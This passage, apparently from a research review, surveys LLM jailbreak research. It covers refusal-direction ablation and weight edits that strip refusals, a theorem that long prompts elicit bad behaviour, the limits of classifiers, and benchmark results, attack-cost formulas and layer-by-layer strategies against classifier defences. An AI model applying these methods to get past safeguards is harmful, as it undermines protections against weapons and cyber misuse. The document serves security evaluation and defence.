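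Editing the weights can make the erasure permanent. Dombrowski and colleagues used this kind of direct editing in their safety-gap experiments. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the edit cost less than $5 in computing and hardly changed scores on most general tests. At least in these models, refusal seems to be nearly separate from the abilities it restricts.

Some jailbreaks that only change the prompt may work through the same mechanism. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a meaningless-looking string to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The parts of the model that normally respond to the harmful instruction had shifted their attention to the string. This result comes from one string on one model, and they warn that their findings may not hold for the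 best proprietary models.

Later studies have revised the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. A crude intervention can therefore still control refusal, even though more than one direction is involved.

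A more important revision separates refusing from recognising harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model along a "harmfulness" direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing how harmful it judges the instructions to be. *HARC* (2026) uses this distinction to compare jailbreaks. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while an attack that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both. These two results fit the two explanations from 2023 quite well, since role-play sets other aims against a danger the model has recognised, while the disguise keeps the model from recognising the danger. A third attack, which used automated rewording, lowered the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, which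 neither explanation obviously predicts.

### Where reasoning models refuse

A reasoning model could settle on a refusal at any point in its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five chains of thought per request from each of four open-weight reasoning models, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affects the outcome. For some requests to a small DeepSeek model, slightly changing the first sentence of the reasoning turned refusal into compliance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had learned to reason about a written policy, reached its decision more gradually.

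Erasing the refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in models without reasoning, and it typically lowered their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30%. That drop comes from this method, since OpenAI's fine-tuning of the larger gpt-oss-120b removed refusals without such a drop.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of activations and written reasoning in one small DeepSeek model, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

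| Activations | Written reasoning | Requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Rewritten by the altered model | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten by the altered model | 48% |

The original reasoning partly counteracted the intervention, and the rewritten reasoning preserved some of the intervention's effect even after the activations returned to normal. Someone with the weights can change both the activations and the reasoning. A customer of a proprietary model can influence the reasoning only through the prompt, unless the provider allows more.

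Refusal also depends on how well a model is trained. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly trained reasoning models, the internal refusal signal stays high through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply just before the answer. Better-trained models showed little or no drop.

### A theorem about long prompts

All these weaknesses might be faults that better training could repair. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that one weakness is more basic. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

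P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function *B* rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has three main assumptions:

- *α* is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) by more than *β* on average, where *β* is a positive constant.

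Then for any *ε* > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below *γ* + *ε*. The prompt needs at most about

(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences. In words, if training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, a long enough prompt can bring it back.

The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. Suppose one part in a million of the bakery chatbot's text comes from a gossip who gives away every recipe. Each sentence of the prompt that sounds like the gossip raises the odds that the gossip is writing, so the chatbot continues in the same way. With *β* = 5, each sentence multiplies those odds by at least *e*⁵, or about 148, on a typical run. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula guarantees success within four sentences. If the bakery makes the gossip a thousand times rarer, the formula still guarantees success within five.

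Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat with personality traits such as disagreeableness. They couldn't extract the model's real P₋, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They also found signs that preference training lowers *α* but raises *β*, which would make bad behaviour rarer and easier to single out, but they leave this as a conjecture.

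### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that *α* is above zero looks safe, because language models normally give every text some probability. But the theorem requires a source that stays bad after every prompt, which is a much stronger condition than an occasional bad sentence. It also requires that *β* not shrink. A real model adapts to its prompt, so the two sources might become harder to tell apart as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of the result still holds if *β* shrinks slowly enough.

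The proof also doesn't distinguish the user's text from the model's, but chat models learn to. In an extension to conversations, the attacker has to write more, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. A chain of thought that cites a safety policy might have the same effect, but the theorem predates models that reason this way and doesn't address them.

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be badly behaved. It doesn't guarantee a long, accurate answer.

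### Existing and being cheap to find

The theorem shows that a jailbreak exists, but its method for finding one requires sentences from P₋, which nobody can observe directly. Someone with open weights can fine-tune a substitute for P₋, as Wolf and colleagues did, but removing the model's refusals would be simpler. An attacker targeting a proprietary model has to build the substitute from another model, and it may not be close enough to work.

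Other proofs also show that jailbreaks exist without showing how hard they are to carry out. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a model with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because anyone can pad the prompt with harmless text, but this doesn't help an attacker find the first one. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves from different assumptions that jailbreaks are unavoidable unless a model's answers are concentrated in an extremely safe region, but its definition counts a prompt as a jailbreak even if it rarely works. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts on average.

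*Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers a convenient measure of the difficulty. If *q* is the chance that one randomly altered version of a request succeeds, its barrier is

*E* = −log *q*.

A request with *q* = 1% has a barrier of 4.6 and takes about 100 attempts. With *q* at one in a billion, the barrier is 20.7 and the attacker needs about a billion attempts. At one cent per attempt, the first jailbreak costs $1 and the second $10 million, and a provider that watches for misuse would probably close the account long before the billionth attempt. Under an existence theorem, both models are equally breakable, so no one could have used it to predict how much the cost of a jailbreak varies among proprietary models.

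### Theoretical limits on classifiers

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues concerns the model's own probabilities and not the classifiers around it. Let *D*(*s*, *y*) be 1 if the classifiers let prompt *s* and answer *y* through, and 0 if they block either. The chance that the user receives *y* is

P(*y* | *s*) × *D*(*s*, *y*),

which can be zero even when the model is almost certain to write *y*. The prompts in the proof might also be easy to catch, because they consist of sentences typical of the bad behaviour. The nearest the theorem comes to covering classifiers is an extension in which a scorer picks the best of *n* answers. This adds only (log *n*)/*β* sentences to the prompt, but the scorer has to release one of the answers, while a classifier can block them all.

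Classifiers also have theoretical limits. Wei and colleagues argued informally that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a filter can't recognize a harmful message it can't decode. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The paper constructs a model that solves these puzzles and follows the instructions inside. Any filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish a harmful prompt from an innocent one.

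Ball and colleagues' result for output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it depends on the harm being difficult to recognise in the answer. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The limit may therefore matter more for hacking, where an attack can look like ordinary security work, than for explicit instructions for making a weapon.

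They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they prove only that filters fail for certain specially constructed models, which they admit may behave in contrived ways. The filters they consider also have no access to the model's internals, whereas a provider has the weights and can build a classifier that reads the activations.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another limit on defences that transform prompts smoothly while keeping the model useful. It expressly excludes filters with a sharp cut-off, combinations of several defences, and human review. The theorem therefore does not apply to a provider that blocks suspicious requests outright, runs more than one classifier, or has staff examine flagged accounts.

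## Standardised jailbreak tests of proprietary models

Theorems show that jailbreaks exist, but only testing can show how hard they are to find on a particular product. In a standardised test, testers run the same attacks and harmful requests against several models and score every answer the same way. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the most detailed public test of this kind on leading proprietary models, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

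The four models on the leaderboard were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, each its developer's flagship at the time. The testers used the providers' own APIs, so an attack had to get past both the model's refusal training and any classifiers the provider ran.

### How FAR.AI built its attacks

FAR.AI started from 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can present a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a story. Another 21 strengthen an attack without presenting the request. Seventeen change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Providers tend to block exact wordings once they circulate, so the team rewrote the public versions, and the test therefore measures whether a model resists known techniques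 in new wording.

The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work but not tailoring them to any model. Both pools covered the 23 main techniques roughly evenly, so the expert's 500 were not all variations on one technique.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating any intent, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. FAR.AI generated most of the requests with a jailbroken DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used other open-weight models to rate the technical requests because proprietary models often refused to.

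Running every attack on every request for four models would have taken over two million conversations. FAR.AI saved most of that work by testing in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. It tried each attack on eight requests and kept the attack if at least four succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. It tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

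The first stage probably threw away few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight requests.

### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

The table counts each jailbreak once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost in the random search |
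|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Someone drawing combinations at random would need, on average, about 16 draws to find a universal jailbreak on Grok (63 successes in 1,000) and about 56 on Gemini (18 in 1,000). The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so the first or second one would usually be enough. These success rates are about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. The counts in the table understate the benefit of expertise because the expert pool was only half as large.

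No successes in 1,000 draws doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a fraction *p* of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them every time would be

(1 − *p*)^1000.

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so roughly one combination in 330 could still work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI could have missed them all by chance. The limit applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, not to other kinds of attack.

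FAR.AI also tested some earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the strong results for Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on a single release. SpaceXAI's newer model improved only in biology, where the expert pool contained ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

The expert's attacks tended to work best in the same domains as random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. A provider could therefore use a cheap automated search to find where its defences are weak before hiring experts.

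### Plain refusals and blocked requests

FAR.AI also sent each model the 360 requests with no jailbreak, ten times each. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each did so for one request, and Grok for 15. On this test alone, Sol and Gemini would seem equally safe, although one of them had hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

The provider's system blocked some of these plain requests before they reached the model. The table shows how often this happened. Where the rates for technical and openly harmful requests differed, it gives both as a range.

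| Domain | Fable 5 | Sol | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Cyber | 100% | 81–94% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6–11% | 0% | 0% |

All four providers blocked most biological requests, which may well be why biology was the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. But a system that blocks plain requests won't necessarily block disguised ones. Grok's system stopped 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to jailbreak by FAR.AI's refined cost estimate.

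A model does not always need this kind of block to resist universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's system let nearly all the plain chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Sol either. Sol's refusal training must have worked, or OpenAI must have screened its reasoning or answers later.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI got $58 and $278 by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker's position is different, because one jailbreak is enough and the attacker has to check that it is reliable. The paper's appendix therefore calculates a second estimate. In simplified notation,

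expected cost = *c* × *m* × *N* × *R*,

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *m* is the average number of attempts spent on each combination, *N* is the number of combinations the attacker has to go through, and *R* is a correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors get a full test of 103 attempts. That is enough to accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% four times out of five, while accepting one with a true rate of 75% only one time in 20. If a share *s* of combinations survive the quick check, then

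*m* = 8 + *s* × (103 − 8).

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 5% of combinations pass the quick check, one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak and *R* is 2. Then *m* is 12.75, and the expected cost is 0.01 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $12.75. An attacker who skipped the quick check would make 103 attempts on every combination and pay $103.

The correction for duplicates is the most debatable part. Timm and colleagues correctly reason that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. But an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool needs the same number of draws per success even if the successful attacks are all similar. The correction makes more sense for an attacker whose pool is somewhat different and might not contain the one trick that works.

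With all the corrections, the estimates for each domain are:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

Without the quick check, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in cyber at only $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. The corrected figure is more than eight times higher, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to which of Grok's domains is weakest, but a much better guide to how the models rank. When the team varied its assumptions one at a time, Grok was always the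 cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives the same bound in every domain where it found nothing, including biology on Grok, so the figure can't show which well-defended model is stronger. The figure is best read as a bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would need about 330 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

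FAR.AI's main claim was that costs varied more than a hundredfold. After the corrections, that is still true of Grok in two domains, where the bound for the strongest models is 139 and 104 times Grok's cost. In cyber, the bound is 24 times Gemini's cost.

These sums assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time. The formula also leaves out the risk of getting caught, although someone working through the list would send a provider hundreds of requests about weapons, many of them badly disguised. A skilled attacker might spend less, however, because they wouldn't choose combinations at random.

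### How reliable the scoring was

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored every answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it covered. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success. The team drew up the checklists from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so the score measures whether an answer has the expected kind of content, not whether that content is correct.

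To check the judge, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers. They blindly reviewed the 84 cases where they and the judge disagreed, and changed 18 of their own labels. Compared with the final labels, the judge was right 89% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successes.

Those misses make the 75% rule much stricter than it looks. If a jailbreak truly works on a share *r* of requests, the judge will on average report

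0.764*r* + 0.023(1 − *r*).

For this to reach 75%, *r* has to be about 98%. So FAR.AI probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks, perhaps by a lot.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes and gave no false alarms. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average and would usually fail the test. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks might therefore be partly due to the judge's errors as well as the providers' safeguards. The errors can't be the whole explanation, because the expert attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the same test in biology ten times. The miss rate is also based on only 60 successful biology answers, and it is probably lower when a jailbreak produces full, detailed answers.

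The check also could not measure how often the judge would miss a successful jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because by the final labels none of the 200 answers from those models, out of 600 in total, was a success. The red-teamers at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successes but reversed all five on a second look, so such answers can be hard even for people to classify.

### Attacks that FAR.AI left out

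The test used only attacks that were fixed in advance. FAR.AI excluded methods that send a model many versions of an attack and use its responses to improve the next version. These methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them for 1,500 attacks would have been too expensive. The launch statement therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", meaning that models may be more vulnerable than their results show.

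The test also covered only ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This limitation matters most for cyber misuse, where someone may want the model to carry out an attack and not just describe one.

The models ran at high reasoning settings, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, except that Fable 5 and Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage. This should have made it easier for attacks on those two to reach the second stage, so an unfair setting is unlikely to explain why they did better than the others.

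### Thirty attacks on GPT-5.2

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro …* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues reported results that look far worse. They ran 30 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 3,000 answers per model. Some jailbreaks were fixed, while others adapted over several exchanges. The table also shows how often the models gave safe answers on five ordinary safety benchmarks, including questions about social bias.

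| Model | Safe answers on ordinary benchmarks | Safe answers under attack | Requests that withstood all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 did best by every measure. Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast on the ordinary benchmarks but behind it under attack.

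GPT-5.2 was safe in 54.3% of its answers, an average that includes answers to attacks that hardly ever work. All 30 attack methods failed for only 6% of requests. The second figure reflects a more realistic attacker, since someone whose first method fails can try another.

However, the 6% is probably too pessimistic, because false alarms add up over 30 attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe answers, as FAR.AI's did, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 safe answers is

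1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 50%.

So a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to withstand all 30 attacks on only about half the requests. Ma and colleagues also used each attack's original judge for this column. Some of those judges only check for stock refusal phrases, a method that greatly overstated attack success in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

A different judge, the open-weight model Qwen3Guard, produced the figures for safe answers under attack. It classed 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it classed at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. This can happen when a model starts by refusing and then gives the information anyway. Without a check against human labels, it's hard to tell how many of these answers leaked information and how many the judge misclassified.

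Attacks that adapted over several exchanges were the most consistently effective, while fixed templates had limited success. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which helps explain why the strongest models looked so much better on its leaderboard. The models it tested were also half a year newer.

### The MLCommons benchmark

One way to make jailbreak tests more comparable is to have an industry body run them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the first complete results of such an effort in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, tested eight models for this release, all of them open-weight. Testing a proprietary model would have meant sending the secret test prompts to its provider, whose terms of service might forbid jailbreak attempts. MLCommons plans to add proprietary models later.

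The design would work for either kind of model. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and weapons of mass destruction. Each model first gets the plain request, then the same request inside known jailbreaks, all in a single message. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

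Comparing a model's answers with and without a jailbreak separates the jailbreak's effect from the model's ordinary behaviour. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests and 22% under attack, the jailbreak adds only two percentage points.

Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks. The rise was largest for violent crimes (from 1.56% to 16.67%) and indiscriminate weapons (from 3.65% to 17.85%), which the models had refused most reliably when the requests were plain. Role-play and similar templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encodings and small changes to the wording.

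The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the large models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests. These models may have detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judge failed to interpret. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

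The benchmark's judge is a serious limitation. On 859 answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At these rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9% unsafe, yet the benchmark's overall results were 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore wrongly flag a much smaller share of safe answers on the full benchmark than on the labelled sample, presumably because the full set contains more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results.

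Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise and trust comparisons between models more. They accept that the judge's errors may differ from model to model, so small differences between models are unreliable too.

### Newer proprietary models

The most recent results for the models of autumn 2026 come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. The company estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its attacks include single messages and longer conversations.

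| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but the difference was much smaller than on FAR.AI's leaderboard. All three models were slightly less well defended in biology than in chemistry, whereas biology was the best-defended domain in FAR.AI's test.

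If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in chemistry after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon, but one success might yield only a single answer. If each success came from a trick that worked on only one request, a model could fail 1.4% of the time and still have no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's 1.4% for its successor Astra are therefore compatible, and they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse.

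Gray Swan also runs public contests with prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 2.8% of the time. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model.

Artificial Analysis launched a broader safety ranking on 1 December. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, some of them inside common jailbreaks, and for answering harmless ones. A model therefore can't win by refusing everything, but a high rank doesn't necessarily indicate strong resistance. Suppose harmful requests counted twice as much as harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, while one that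 refused 90% and answered 95% would score 91.7, despite letting through ten times as many harmful requests.

The ranking is based on tests of proprietary models through their providers' systems and of open-weight models run locally without classifiers. These conditions are reasonably close to what a determined misuser would face in each case, but the ranking doesn't show whether a proprietary model's score comes from the model itself or from the classifiers around it.

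### Why GPT-5.4 scores 3% in one test and 36% in another

Two security rankings differ widely on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models and found that single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, one of the lowest rates in the group. The ranking site 0DIN recorded 492 successes in 1,385 attempts, or 36%, and ranked GPT-5.4 as the riskiest model, above Grok 4.20. Both results could be accurate, because an attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model.

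Such differences arise partly because each test chooses requests and attacks to suit its own purpose, and these choices affect the success rate whichever model is tested. 0DIN uses exploits that researchers have already validated, so its collection favours attacks that have worked before. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of 12 trial models had answered unsafely, then preferred those that most of the models had handled safely. FAR.AI looked for technical requests that are hard to give an innocent reason for.

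Measured success rates also depend on the judge's standard. MLCommons had trouble reproducing some published rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, others require a serious attempt to answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. FAR.AI's standard is among the strictest, since an answer has to pass three separate scores.

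Attackers usually succeed more often when they have more attempts. When Cisco's attackers could continue the conversation over several messages, their success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. It rose by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro but fell against three Amazon models, so no single factor could convert single-message results into multi-message ones.

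Settings can matter as much as the model. In Cisco's tests, the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. That difference is larger than the gap between many competing products, but a table that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" doesn't show it. Customers also may not know which setting an app uses.

How testers combine their results can also determine how vulnerable a model appears. FAR.AI's three jailbreaks from May each worked on almost every request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in the MLCommons benchmark the model gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. MLCommons averaged over 11 general-purpose attacks, each limited to a single message. FAR.AI reported each attack separately, and two of them needed control over more than the user's message. An average can help a company estimate how a model will cope with casual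 misuse, but the best attack matters more when an attacker can choose the method.

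## Expert attacks on the best-defended systems

None of the 1,500 fixed attacks that FAR.AI tried on GPT-5.6 Sol was a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the same model before launch, its experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards between rounds, so AISI may have faced weaker ones than FAR.AI did. AISI's experts could also learn from each failure and change their next attempt, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not allow.

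As a rough calculation, suppose the bakery puts three separate defences around its chatbot. Each defence takes a different trick to beat, and one trick in 20 works against it. A customer who tries random sets of three tricks, and learns only whether the recipe came out, needs 20³ = 8,000 attempts on average. A customer who can tell which defence stopped the last attempt can work on them one at a time, and needs about 3 × 20 = 60.

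OpenAI gave AISI's testers the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that screens answers, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers get none of this information, so an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer.

Experts can also invent attacks and automate the search for them. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

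### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These attacks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

But jailbreaking had become harder. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

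The two times reflect somewhat different work, because the expert on the first system found and applied an attack that was already public, while the second system required a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the first system might have taken hours to break instead of ten minutes. The improvement still matters, because resisting public attacks keeps out people who can't invent their own, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But one team made both measurements, and Davies describes attack time as a rough measure.

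His figures also show that progress was uneven. On one model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harm. Across different providers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The rise from minutes to hours therefore applies to certain products in one heavily defended domain.

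The later figures are for hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many exchanges. They needed six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix. Experts often needed only hours with GPT-5.6 too. OpenAI's defences against hacking now seem to take experts about as long to break as the best biological defences did in 2025, although differences in access and requests make the comparison rough.

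### How constitutional classifiers work

Better refusal training explains only part of the extra effort. Several companies have also added classifiers, and Anthropic has published the most detail about its own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. For chemistry, it allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks help with purifying restricted ones.

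A language model with no refusal training then writes large numbers of requests and answers of each kind. Software varies them, for example by translating them or adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic then fine-tunes smaller or similar-sized models as classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. If a new threat appears, staff can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

The original design used two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other estimated, after each token of the model's answer, the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If that estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

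To see how much each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that red-teamers had written to beat the whole system:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training barely helped against these attackers, while the classifiers stopped nearly all their attacks. The rate with no safeguards is low, probably because the red-teamers changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model often gave little harmful detail. In a separate test with computer-generated jailbreaks, an improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

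### What the bounty hunters found

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

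Nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Nine of the 113 reports included answers to at least seven questions, so some of them might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's 75% rule. But Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the scoring, by rewording the questions to sound harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points because of their length.

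The bigger problem with this result is that the prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Jailbreaks are much easier to stop at a block rate that high than at one customers would accept.

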